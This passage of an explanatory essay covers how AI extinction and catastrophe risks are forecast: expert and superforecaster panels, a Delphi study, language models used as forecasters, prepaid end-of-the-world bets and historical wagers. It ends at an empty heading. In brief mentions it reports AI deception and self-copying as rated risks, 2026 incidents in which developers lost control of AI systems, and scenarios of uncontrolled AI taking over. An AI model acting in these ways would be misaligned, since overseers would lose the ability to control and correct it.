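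Organisers can use ordinary scoring rules on the questions for 2030, which gives forecasters a reason to think hard about them. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction, the four most informative events, and how each would change the risk. But a tree also needs a probability of extinction after each event, and Jackson and colleagues note that it is difficult to get well-calibrated numbers for such networks from experts. If AI shuts people out of ordinary life by 2030, researchers can check whether the superforecasters raise their extinction estimates to 3.35%, as their answers implied, but not whether 3.35% is right.

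## What do forecasters say about disasters short of extinction?

Forecasting panels have begun to ask about events much smaller than extinction, such as a disaster that kills 50 people, because researchers can observe whether they happen and score the forecasts. Harford adds that we might learn something about the larger risks from smaller losses of money or life. Some critics of extinction forecasts also like this approach. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* objects that these probabilities don't come from any validated model or method, but one of its two authors advises LEAP and considers the panel extremely valuable.

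### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

In LEAP's ninth wave, held from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause at least $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Some frontier AI laws use a similar threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries but set the damage at $1 billion, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026).

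The result may be known before 2050. Both experts and superforecasters thought that, if the event happens, there is a 25% chance it will come by 2031 and a 50% chance it will come by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives an overall chance of roughly 16% to 18% by 2031 and 31% to 35% by 2035.

The result would be weak evidence about which group to trust, though. It will favour the superforecasters by 1.13 to 1 (70% to 62%) if the event happens by 2050, and the experts by 1.27 to 1 (38% to 30%) if it doesn't. In the XPT, AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 eight times as likely as superforecasters did. If LEAP's two groups disagree about extinction in the same way, the outcome of the smaller disaster question can't settle that disagreement, because they gave similar answers to it.

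One could still try to estimate the chance of extinction by extrapolating from smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' estimate for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 as 2%. LEAP uses the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, which is the death of a tenth of humanity within five years. Today that would mean over 800 million deaths, about 16 million times the 50 deaths in the smaller event, yet the experts thought the smaller event only 31 times as likely. If the probability falls by the same proportion with every tenfold increase in deaths, each increase cuts it by about 40%. Another tenfold increase, from a tenth of humanity to all of it, would give a 1.2% chance of extinction by 2050.

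That figure is very unreliable. The 62% includes events that cost a lot of money and kill nobody, and the last tenfold increase is harder to reach than the earlier ones because it requires killing even people in bunkers and on remote islands. How much harder depends on the cause, and the XPT's superforecasters thought it far harder for a nuclear war than for AI. A count of small disasters helps estimate the risk of extinction only if the same causes produce both.

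A small disaster could also make a large one less likely. Some LEAP forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before deaths came close to 10% of humanity. In the conditional-tree interviews, superforecasters' estimates would have risen most if AI had caused many deaths and the response had been ineffective. A disaster that killed fifty people would therefore suggest a higher risk of extinction if nothing were done in response, but might suggest a lower one if strict regulation followed.

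LEAP also asked whether the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released them. Forecasts of observable events are easier to score than forecasts of extinction, but people can still disagree about whether an event has happened.

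### Slow and rapid progress

LEAP asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe under different assumptions about AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These were the experts' medians:

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
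| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

"Slow" may be a misleading name. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) argued that even the slowest scenario in an earlier LEAP report required respondents to imagine something close to AGI. If that is right, the left-hand column doesn't show the risk if AI stalls, which could be lower still.

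In the table, the experts' median risk of catastrophe by 2100 is 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, but these numbers could arise even if speed had no effect. Suppose governments are equally likely to be lax or strict about AI, and the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 11% under lax governments and 1% under strict ones, however fast AI improves. Suppose also that progress is rapid 90% of the time under lax governments and 10% of the time under strict ones, and slow otherwise. Someone who learns that progress was rapid should then be 90% confident that governments were lax, and should put the risk at 0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 1% = 10%. Someone who learns that it was slow should put the risk at 2%. In this example, slowing AI down without changing the governments would not reduce the risk.

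Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* calls this a known flaw in conditional forecasting, since people usually want to know what a change would cause. LEAP's forecasters do seem to think speed itself matters. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. That could plausibly cause some of the fivefold difference, but the survey included no question about how much. The Forecasting Research Institute says only that the scenarios allow it to "partially identify" the additional risk.

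The scenarios also differ in how capable AI is in 2030, which is not quite the same as how fast it progresses. If progress is slow until 2030, AI could still reach the rapid scenario's capabilities by 2045, leaving 55 years of exposure to it before 2100. Yet the experts gave the slow scenario only a 2% risk. They may believe that 15 extra years of preparation would make a great difference, or that slow progress until 2030 would suggest that such AI is very far off.

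The same wave produced forecasts that researchers can check sooner. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The median expert forecast losses of $25 billion in 2026 under slow progress and $31 billion under rapid progress, rising to $46 billion and $70 billion in 2031. Under rapid progress, the experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Neither outcome would be a global catastrophe, though lasting authoritarian rule is one way humanity could lose its future without dying out.

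The tenth wave, from 16 June to 7 July, asked about benefits instead of catastrophes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expects 500,000 deaths a year from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. If that difference lasted from 2050 to 2100, rapid progress would save about 58 million lives from these three diseases. Raising the chance of losing at least 800 million people from 2% to 10% adds at least 64 million expected deaths. These totals are crude because they treat medians as averages and leave out every other disease, but they show that people can expect rapid progress to be dangerous without expecting it to be bad on balance.

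### Eighteen risks above 10%

The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, published in June 2026, produced much more alarming numbers. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). In three rounds in late 2025, they rated 24 kinds of AI risk, each judging severity only for risks within their own expertise. Assuming governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The table shows the mean probabilities of catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity. For the right-hand column, the experts assumed "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

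| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or self-copying | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% |

LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at no more than 1%, even with rapid progress. But LEAP's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, while the Delphi study counted anything that caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or damage on a civilisational scale to things such as democracy or privacy. LEAP's threshold is more than 800 times the Delphi study's million deaths, so a danger can clearly meet the Delphi definition without coming close to LEAP's. The financial threshold is also lower than it sounds.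 Five years of cybercrime losses at the level Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 would total about $105 billion, although AI is responsible for only part of that and an expert might not count five years of separate frauds as one catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues make the same point about forecasting tournaments, whose estimates of the probability of a much larger death toll by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. They also admit that the three thresholds may not be equally severe. Permanent global authoritarian rule, one of their examples of civilisational damage, might be comparable to 100 million deaths rather than one million.

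The method probably also raised the numbers. Experts spread their probability over five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea what would happen might put 20% on each, which is close to the figures at the top of the table. The published figures are also means, so a few very high answers could raise them well above the typical expert's estimate.

The forecasts for the 18 risks shouldn't be combined into one, because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If each risk had a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But if all the risks led to the same few disasters, the total could be little more than the highest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri's team didn't ask for a total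 and warn readers not to infer one.

The mitigation scenario is closer to a causal question than LEAP's scenarios are, because experts were asked what would happen if people took action. But the description was deliberately short, so experts may have pictured anything from a few voluntary tests to a licensing system. The fall from 21.5% to 12% is an average across whatever measures they imagined.

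### Nuclear war and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute says in *About FRI* that it also assembles experts and skilled forecasters to make predictions about nuclear risk and bioweapons. The XPT's superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a global catastrophe by 2100.

If AI progress is rapid, LEAP's experts gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and the median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, the 2% risk from AI was about 30% of the total, which implies a total of about 6.7%. Nuclear war, pandemics and everything else would then contribute about five percentage points in either scenario. This estimate is rough, because it combines medians from different questions, but it suggests that the experts didn't expect AI progress to change the other dangers much.

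Some forecasters would object to separating the causes. Those who attributed a large share of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others regarded the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right. If a general launches missiles because an AI system misread a radar signal, the first group might count the deaths as AI-related and the second might attribute them to nuclear war. The two groups would then assign AI different shares of the same total.

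The Institute for Security and Technology and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 42 experts on nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction about AI and nuclear weapons (*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 2026). About three-quarters thought that AI would affect deterrence or strategic stability. When choosing their top three risks, 62% included mistaken or ambiguous AI recommendations, and the same share included the tendency to trust a machine when there is little time to decide. These answers describe ways a nuclear war might start but don't give a probability for one.

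In the main survey, which covered national security professionals more widely, respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause at least 10 million deaths by 2050, and 40% of them put it at 5% or higher. The median was therefore below 5%, which is compatible with the 2% that LEAP's experts gave for a death toll about 80 times larger. The survey closed before the incidents of summer 2026 in which AI developers lost control of their systems.

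Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so forecasters have no recent series of small nuclear wars to learn from. Epidemics give them more small events to study. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* summarises a study in which the institute asked 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median specialist put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching teams of experts on a test of solving virology problems. At a constant rate, the total risk over the 24 years to 2050 would be about 7% at the lower figure and 30% at the higher one. Researchers can check whether AI has reached the benchmarks long before they know whether such an epidemic will happen.

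### When AI systems make the forecasts

On 11 September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), in which a group of leading language models forecasts disasters. Each model chooses its own web searches, then submits probabilities with a short explanation and its main sources. The exercise is repeated every week, according to *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026). Using models makes it practical to ask the same questions at many thresholds and deadlines, which would soon tire a human panel.

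The questions range from an AI-caused loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of 10% of humanity. Harford reports that AIRO's estimates for the largest of these disasters were below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The estimate for a catastrophe from any cause was 8.5% by 2050.

These figures are close to those of LEAP's experts, who gave 0.3% and 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by the same dates. The agreement is less impressive because the models could search the web, where the institute publishes LEAP's results. Adjusting a model's forecast towards those results would be reasonable, but the forecast would then not be independent of the experts' forecasts.

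AI systems now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, according to Astral Codex Ten. That is a good reason to take AIRO's forecasts of smaller losses seriously, but a weaker reason to trust its forecasts of catastrophe, just as a superforecaster's record on elections is weak evidence that their extinction forecasts are accurate. AIRO also forecasts how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. In the institute's earlier tests, AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and specialists thought the systems still trailed the best human forecasters.

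In November 2026, Kauk put ESPAI's general question to 241 language models without web access, and their median answer was 10%. This doesn't contradict AIRO's lower figures, because ESPAI's question includes permanent disempowerment and has no deadline. At their default settings, the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers and malicious use in almost none.

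The middle 90% of researchers' answers to the same question ranged from 0% to 70%, and their standard deviation was five times that of the models. Kauk warns against treating the models' closer agreement as the result of independent judgements. The models' answers echo published polls of experts, and probably also reflect choices developers made when shaping the models' behaviour. Of the models' explanations, 18% mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like, and others may have relied on them without mentioning them. The models' figure of 10% lies between the researchers' 2023 median of 5% and mean of 16.2%, so it doesn't simply copy either, but a model trained on both could easily produce a number in between.

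Shared sources greatly reduce the value of a large sample. If the errors of n forecasters have an average pairwise correlation of r, their mean is only as reliable as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasters. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, the mean is about as reliable as that of two independent forecasters. The real correlation is unknown, because nobody can compare the models' answers with the true risk.

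Two of Kauk's results are harder to explain as copying. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer gave roughly the same best estimate but raised the upper end of their range. The more capable models' estimates may reflect information about their own abilities that weaker models lack, or they may reflect more training on what worried people have written. Kauk suggests testing whether the estimates persist when developers leave published estimates out of the training data.

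## How does a bet on the end of the world work?

Two people who disagree about extinction can bet on it, but in an ordinary bet the pessimist can't win anything. Suppose Ben, who gives a 10% chance of human extinction within ten years, bets against Ada, who gives 1%. Ada promises him $95 if humanity dies out, and Ben promises her $5 if it survives. By their own estimates, Ben gains $5 on average and Ada gains $4. But if humanity dies out, nobody will be left to pay or collect the $95, so the only possible payment is Ben's $5 to Ada.

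Ada can get round this by paying at the start. Ben keeps the money if the world ends and repays a larger sum if it doesn't. Garett Jones, an economist at George Mason University, described the idea for Econlib (2012) and called it an "uninsurance policy", because the pessimist collects the premium first and pays out only if things turn out fine. In his example, a person who expects US government bonds to be worthless in 12 years takes $1 now and promises to repay $2 with collateral, or maybe $4 without. A promise of $4 from someone with an even chance of paying is worth the same, on average, as $2 from someone certain to pay. Jones thought the main obstacle to such contracts was whether the pessimist could be trusted to repay.

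### Caplan and Yudkowsky

The best-known prepaid bet dates from January 2017. The economist Bryan Caplan, who considers the fear of hostile AI fanciful, paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI has ended the world before 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky wrote the terms, and Caplan published them.

Yudkowsky loses if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface at the deadline. He would lose even if only a few hundred people survived on an island, although the XPT's definition of extinction included populations that small. He would also lose if eight billion people were living comfortably under an AI that had taken permanent control. Survivors deep underground and human minds uploaded to computers would not count.

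The world counts as ended only if an AI outside human control is also diverting most of the resources humanity could ever have used, on Earth and in space, to things of little human value. Caplan would win if somebody deliberately ended the world with an AI they controlled, but not if somebody had just built an AI and let it loose. If life looks normal in 2030, neither man may argue that the world is a simulation or that an AI is deceiving everyone.

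Yudkowsky's stated reason for betting, partly a joke, was to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. Caplan had won every public bet he had made, while Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, one on a Go match and one on the US presidential election. Yudkowsky wrote under Caplan's post that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance" on his part, but added that survival to 2030 had seemed the most he could reasonably ask for. People who cite the bet as his forecast of doom by 2030 therefore read too much into it.

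### The break-even probability

Let X be the sum the optimist pays now, Y the sum due after T years if the world survives, and r the yearly real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation. By the deadline, X would have grown to X(1 + r)ᵀ. If the probability of the world ending is p, the pessimist repays Y with probability 1 − p, so the expected repayment is (1 − p)Y. Neither side has an advantage when

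X(1 + r)ᵀ = (1 − p)Y

Solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = 1 − X(1 + r)ᵀ / Y

In Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet, X is $100, Y is $200 and T is 13 years. With no interest, p* is 50%. At 2% annual interest, $100 grows to $129 and p* is about 35%. At 5%, it grows to $189 and p* is about 6%. A pessimist who puts the probability of the end above p* expects to gain on average, and so does an optimist who puts it below p*.

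The inflation adjustment matters a great deal over 13 years. If prices rose by 3% a year and Yudkowsky owed $200 without the adjustment, his repayment would be worth only $136 in 2017 money. With a real interest rate of 2%, this would lower p* from 35% to 5%.

### Why the stakes don't reveal what anyone believes

Two people can make this bet while agreeing exactly about the risk, so the bet doesn't show that Yudkowsky put the risk above 35% and Caplan below it, even if 2% is about the right interest rate. Suppose both bettors put the risk at 20%. The one who pays first has savings that earn 2%, so her break-even probability is 35% and the bet looks good to her. The other is short of cash and values money now as if the interest rate were 5%. His break-even probability is 6%, so the bet looks good to him too.

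The formula also assumes that the optimist would otherwise have spent the money straight away. If she would have invested it, the end of the world would wipe out the investment as well as the repayment. She then only has to compare $200 with what her $100 would have grown to by 2030, and the comparison is the same whether she puts the risk at 1% or 90%. Caplan sees his own side this way, describing it as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%", the rate at which his $100 would have doubled anyway.

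A similar problem arises for a pessimist who can borrow, because a bank loan would also go unrepaid if the world ended. Scott Sumner, another economist, asked under Caplan's post whether he would have to pay back his mortgage in that case. He thought that without the public debate, the bet was "really just a loan". If Yudkowsky could have borrowed $100 at a real rate below 5.5%, a bank loan would have been better for him than the bet, however worried he was.

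These difficulties are worst for the probabilities that most forecasters give. A 10% chance of extinction within a decade justifies an extra 1.06 percentage points of interest a year on a prepaid bet, and a 1% chance justifies 0.1 points. Ada and Ben's tenfold disagreement therefore changes the interest rate by less than one point, so an observer who misjudged their usual interest rates by a point could mistake one for the other. Robin Hanson, also an economist, had objected to an earlier proposal of Yudkowsky's because such bets would just reveal interest rates, and he was right about risks as small as Ben's.

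Caplan makes a related argument in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026). He says that people who fear AI would obviously borrow massively to enjoy their last years if they took their own view seriously, and that he has never met one who claimed to be doing so. This may be fair to someone who is nearly certain of doom within three years, but it is a poor argument against Ben. He thinks it 90% likely that he will be alive in ten years to repay a loan, so a ten-year loan at 7% effectively costs him 5.9%. Few people would go deep into debt for a discount of that size, especially if they expected to have to repay the debt.

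The amounts can also be too small to show much about what the bettors believe. One reader of Caplan's post mocked the idea of using trivial sums to prove one's sincerity about the most important matters of the day. Another reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody creates a superintelligent AI that isn't aligned and the world survives it. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain from that bet if he thinks the chance of both things happening is below 1%. If he had staked his house at those odds, we could infer a lot about his view of superintelligence, but he may not have thought very hard about a $10 bet.

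### Ten thousand euros on the end of 2027

Greg Colbourn wanted to bet enough money for people to notice. He thought that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and that the chance of doom would be about 90% once it existed. Vasco Grilo took the other side of the bet, and explains how they agreed terms in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024). Grilo sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. In January 2028, Colbourn must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US consumer prices since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation Grilo chooses, probably an animal-welfare charity.

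Colbourn owes the money if he or any of his heirs is still alive at the end of 2027, so the contract depends on the survival of one family. If an accident killed all of them before then, nobody would owe Grilo anything, even if humanity survived.

Grilo checked the terms with a calculation equivalent to the break-even formula. The bet lasts 3.67 years, and he assumed that his money would otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation, which would turn €10,000 into about €12,000. So he needed to receive at least 60% of the €20,000 on average, which corresponds to a p* of 40%. He put the risk of extinction at one in ten million a year, far too low to affect the decision. He expected to receive only 90% of the bet's potential benefits, and almost all the risk he saw was that Colbourn might not pay in full.

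To Colbourn, the bet looked roughly even. According to Grilo, Colbourn's median date for human extinction was a little after January 2028, so he saw a slightly less than 50% chance of never having to repay. If he valued money in 2024 and 2028 equally, he would expect to lose a little. At an interest rate of 5%, he would break even with a 40% chance of never having to repay, so he would expect to gain.

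Some of Grilo's readers thought Colbourn had made a mistake whatever he believed about AI. One of them, Zach Stein-Perlman, suggested borrowing €10,000, giving it to PauseAI and repaying about €15,000 in four years. Colbourn replied that he could only get loans secured on his cryptocurrency. The interest rate was about 10% a year and might rise above 15%, and the loans put his collateral at risk. But even at 15%, he would have owed only about €16,700 when the bet fell due, so the bet was an expensive way to raise money.

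Colbourn made the bet mainly to reduce the risk of extinction. He thought money given to PauseAI in 2024 was worth much more than double the amount in 2028. On that view, the bet was worth making even if he was sure to repay it in full, so his acceptance alone doesn't show that he put the chance of extinction by 2027 above 40%. Likewise, someone who put the chance at 60% might refuse the bet because they had no use for extra money before the end. Colbourn also expected his start-up investments and cryptocurrency to more than double in value if the world survived, which would make repayment easier.

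He also wanted publicity. He said a smaller sum would not have had the same impact, since Caplan and Yudkowsky had already made a small bet, and he offered to go as high as $250,000. He would have preferred an opponent who wanted AI development to speed up, because a bet against someone who already took the danger fairly seriously made less of a statement. One commenter thought it slightly bad for people to present a losing bet as a statement of belief when they hoped to make up the loss in publicity for their cause. The worry is reasonable, because if people often bet for attention, readers can learn less about beliefs from any bet, even one made purely for profit.

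Colbourn also made a bet with Caplan, who announced it on his blog, *Bet On It*, on 21 April 2026, about 3.7 years before the deadline. Caplan paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn must repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by 1 January 2030. Caplan says the terms are those Yudkowsky accepted, but they are much harder on Colbourn, who must repay double after less than four years instead of 13. The last column shows the real interest rate at which p* falls to zero.

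| Bet | Paid first | Due if the world survives | Years | p* at 0% | p* at 2% | p* at 5% | Rate at which p* is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 | 50% | 35% | 6% | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 | 50% | 46% | 40% | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 3.7 | 50% | 46% | 40% | 21% |

Colbourn's two bets are better evidence of pessimism than Yudkowsky's, because an ordinary wish for cash is less likely to explain them. Someone who accepts a real interest rate of 21% can't borrow at a lower rate, gets something besides money from the deal, or thinks there is a good chance of never repaying the money. All three seem to have been true of Colbourn.

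### Who would lend to a person who expects the end?

*Betting on bad futures*, a forum post about Jones's idea, describes a loan to Alice, who expects the world to end in a year, from Bob, who doesn't. A commenter objected that if Alice really believes this, she will spend everything before the year is up, and that Bob, knowing this, will refuse to lend to her. Others answered that she could work off the debt afterwards, but she might go bankrupt instead.

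Collateral would protect Bob, but it can defeat the purpose of the bet. If Alice has to lock up $200 to receive $100, she has less to spend before the end than if she had never made the bet. One of Grilo's readers told Colbourn that he would do better to donate the money he already had than to lock up twice as much. Using a house as collateral avoids part of this problem, because Alice can keep living in it.

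Several people offered to bet against Colbourn, one of them for up to six figures, but he struggled to find a way to guarantee that he would pay if he lost. He offered his rental house as security, but was told that such a contract probably wouldn't be enforceable. He considered escrow, in which a third party holds the money until the deadline, but both sides would have to trust the third party, and his funds would be tied up. An automatic contract on a cryptocurrency network would need far more collateral than the debt, in case prices crashed. He would have preferred to rely on his reputation, which he valued more than the sums involved, but he accepted that strangers couldn't be expected to take his word.

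The risk of default also makes it harder to infer beliefs from a bet's terms. An optimist might see no risk of extinction but a 20% chance that the pessimist won't pay. She would demand the same premium as a lender who trusts the pessimist completely and puts the risk of extinction at 20%. For a $100 bet, forgetfulness may matter more than either risk. One of Caplan's readers thought the main uncertainty was whether both men, or their estates, would remember the bet in 2030 and bother to settle it.

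### After the deadline

Colbourn's debt to Grilo falls due in January 2028, and both of Caplan's bets end two years later. If humanity is still here at the end of 2027, the likelihood ratio will be about 2 to 1 in favour of a person who thought extinction almost impossible over one who gave it a 50% chance. That would be meaningful evidence against a forecast like Colbourn's, but again very little evidence against one like Ben's.

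Survival will be even weaker evidence against people who expect the danger to come later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 5% chance of extinction before 2030 and a 45% chance between then and 2100. If humanity reaches 2030, the first possibility is ruled out, and to be consistent she must put the remaining risk at 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. She would have lost Caplan's bet but gained no reason to worry less about the rest of the century.

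She should care more about why humanity survived. If AI had surpassed people at everything by 2030 and nobody had been harmed, that would be strong evidence against the view that such systems kill everyone. If progress had stalled, or governments had stopped it as PauseAI wants, Caplan would collect the same amount, but the pessimists' main claim would still be untested. The $10 bet from 2008 is better designed in this respect, because Yudkowsky loses it only if someone builds the kind of AI he fears and the world survives.

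## What have public bets and prediction markets shown?

Nobody could collect on a bet after human extinction, so prepaid bets pay the pessimist first. Most other public bets about catastrophe avoid this problem by naming an event that people would live to see, such as a rise in metal prices or a deadly epidemic. These bets are easier to settle, but winning one only shows that the bettor was right about metal prices or epidemics. Connecting the result to human survival takes a further argument.

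### Fermi's offer at Trinity

One of the oldest wagers on the end of the world was probably a joke. Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the US atomic bomb programme, recalled being annoyed when the physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets from other scientists before the first test, Trinity, in New Mexico in July 1945. The bets were on whether the explosion would ignite the atmosphere and, if so, whether it would destroy the whole world or only New Mexico. Slashdot reproduces the recollection from an oral history by Garrett Graff.

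The physicist Edward Teller had earlier raised the possibility that the bomb's heat could start runaway nuclear fusion in the air. Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, said Fermi was making fun of Teller's concern, according to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*), Bethe called the idea "such absolute nonsense" and said his only worry had been that the device wouldn't explode.

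In December 1945 *Time* implied that Fermi had bet on the test ending in worldwide disaster. A letter in Time's *Letters, Dec. 24, 1945* (1945) called this "completely false". The letter doesn't contradict Groves's account, in which Fermi offered to take other people's bets rather than betting on disaster himself.

Nobody who bet that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere could have collected, because even a fire that stopped at the borders of New Mexico would have killed the scientists watching the test. So even a serious offer to bet would have revealed little about what they believed. The scientists also had a betting pool on the size of the explosion, which they could settle. The physicist Isidor Rabi won it with a guess of 18 kilotons.

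### Five metals

The best-known bet about resources began with a prediction about a country's survival. Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist and the author of *The Population Bomb* (1968), had written that he would take "even money that England will not exist in the year 2000". The economist Julian Simon, who thought human ingenuity would keep making raw materials cheaper, offered to take that bet. He also proposed a more realistic one. Ehrlich could pick any raw materials and any date more than a year away, and Simon would bet that their inflation-adjusted price would fall by then.

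Ehrlich and two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. In the autumn of 1980 they bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the basket's inflation-adjusted (real) price was higher ten years later, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him. World population grew by more than 800 million in those ten years, but the real prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

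*Luck or insight* gives the real fall in the basket's price as 36%, although the $576 payment was 58% of the original $1,000. Consumer prices rose by about 59% over the decade, so the basket would have had to cost about $1,585 in 1990 to keep its real value, and $576 is 36% of that. Before adjusting for inflation, the basket cost about the same in 1990 as in 1980.

The bet's result depends heavily on the starting date. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009), in *Luck or Skill?*, repeated the bet for every ten-year period between 1900 and 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of the 98 periods, with an average gain of 10.5%. The decade Simon actually bet on was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich. Ehrlich would also have won 59% of 25-year periods.

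*Luck or insight* replies that metal prices should be compared with wages. Measured in hours of blue-collar work, the basket became cheaper, and Simon would have won, in 54.2% of 110 ten-year periods up to 2019. The contract also cancelled the bet if the United States was at war in September 1990. Without the war years, including those of undeclared wars such as Vietnam, Simon would have won 69.9% of the remaining 73 periods. But the contract specified prices adjusted for inflation, not for wages. If real metal prices rise by 1% a year while real wages rise by 2%, Ehrlich would win the original bet but lose the wage-adjusted one.

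Both counts are weaker evidence than their percentages suggest. Most of the 98 periods share nine of their ten years with the next one, so a single boom in metal prices can give Ehrlich several wins in a row. Only about ten non-overlapping periods fit into the years since 1900. If each side had an even chance, one or the other would win at least six out of ten about three-quarters of the time, so 61% is weak evidence that the odds favoured Ehrlich. Choosing the metals skilfully might have helped him more. *Better lucky than good* (2022) analyses the bet as an investment, using the information both men had in 1980, and finds that with a carefully chosen portfolio Ehrlich should have won more often than not.

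Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, makes the more basic objection that prices reflect how scarce one resource is compared with others, not how much of it is left. If everything became scarce together, the price of copper relative to other goods might not change. On this view, the bet could not have settled the argument about limits to growth, however long it ran.

Simon wanted a second bet, and Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered him one on 15 trends between 1994 and 2004. Their predictions included a warmer climate, more carbon dioxide, fewer species, less cropland per person and a wider gap between rich and poor. Simon refused in 1995, according to *Care to Wager Again?*. He said it was as if he had offered to bet that Olympic athletes would improve and the other side wanted to bet on the condition of the track. He would have lost on 11 of the 15 trends.

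His objection was reasonable for some of them, since people may burn less firewood because they have found a better fuel, but it was weaker for others. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and The Bet* (2026), an obituary by a friend of Ehrlich's, argues that clean air and a stable climate matter a great deal to human welfare but have no market price, so people have no incentive to produce more of them when they become scarce. Simon and Ehrlich never agreed on another measure after the one they accepted in 1980.

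Ehrlich learned something from losing. He told his friend that in 1980 he hadn't known enough economics to appreciate how markets drive down commodity prices. Losers often learn less than he did. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows describes a $100 bet on record temperatures between the climate scientist James Hansen and a sceptic named Ellsaesser. Hansen won when 1990 was the hottest year on all three measures they had agreed on. Ellsaesser said that Hansen had "lucked out" and that his own opinion hadn't changed.

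Similar bets can also get very different amounts of attention. In 1996 Simon bet $1,000 that the real price of timber would fall over five years, and he paid up a year later because he no longer expected it to. The subject and stakes were similar to those of his famous bet with Paul Ehrlich, but people never used the timber bet as an argument against his view of resources.

### A million casualties

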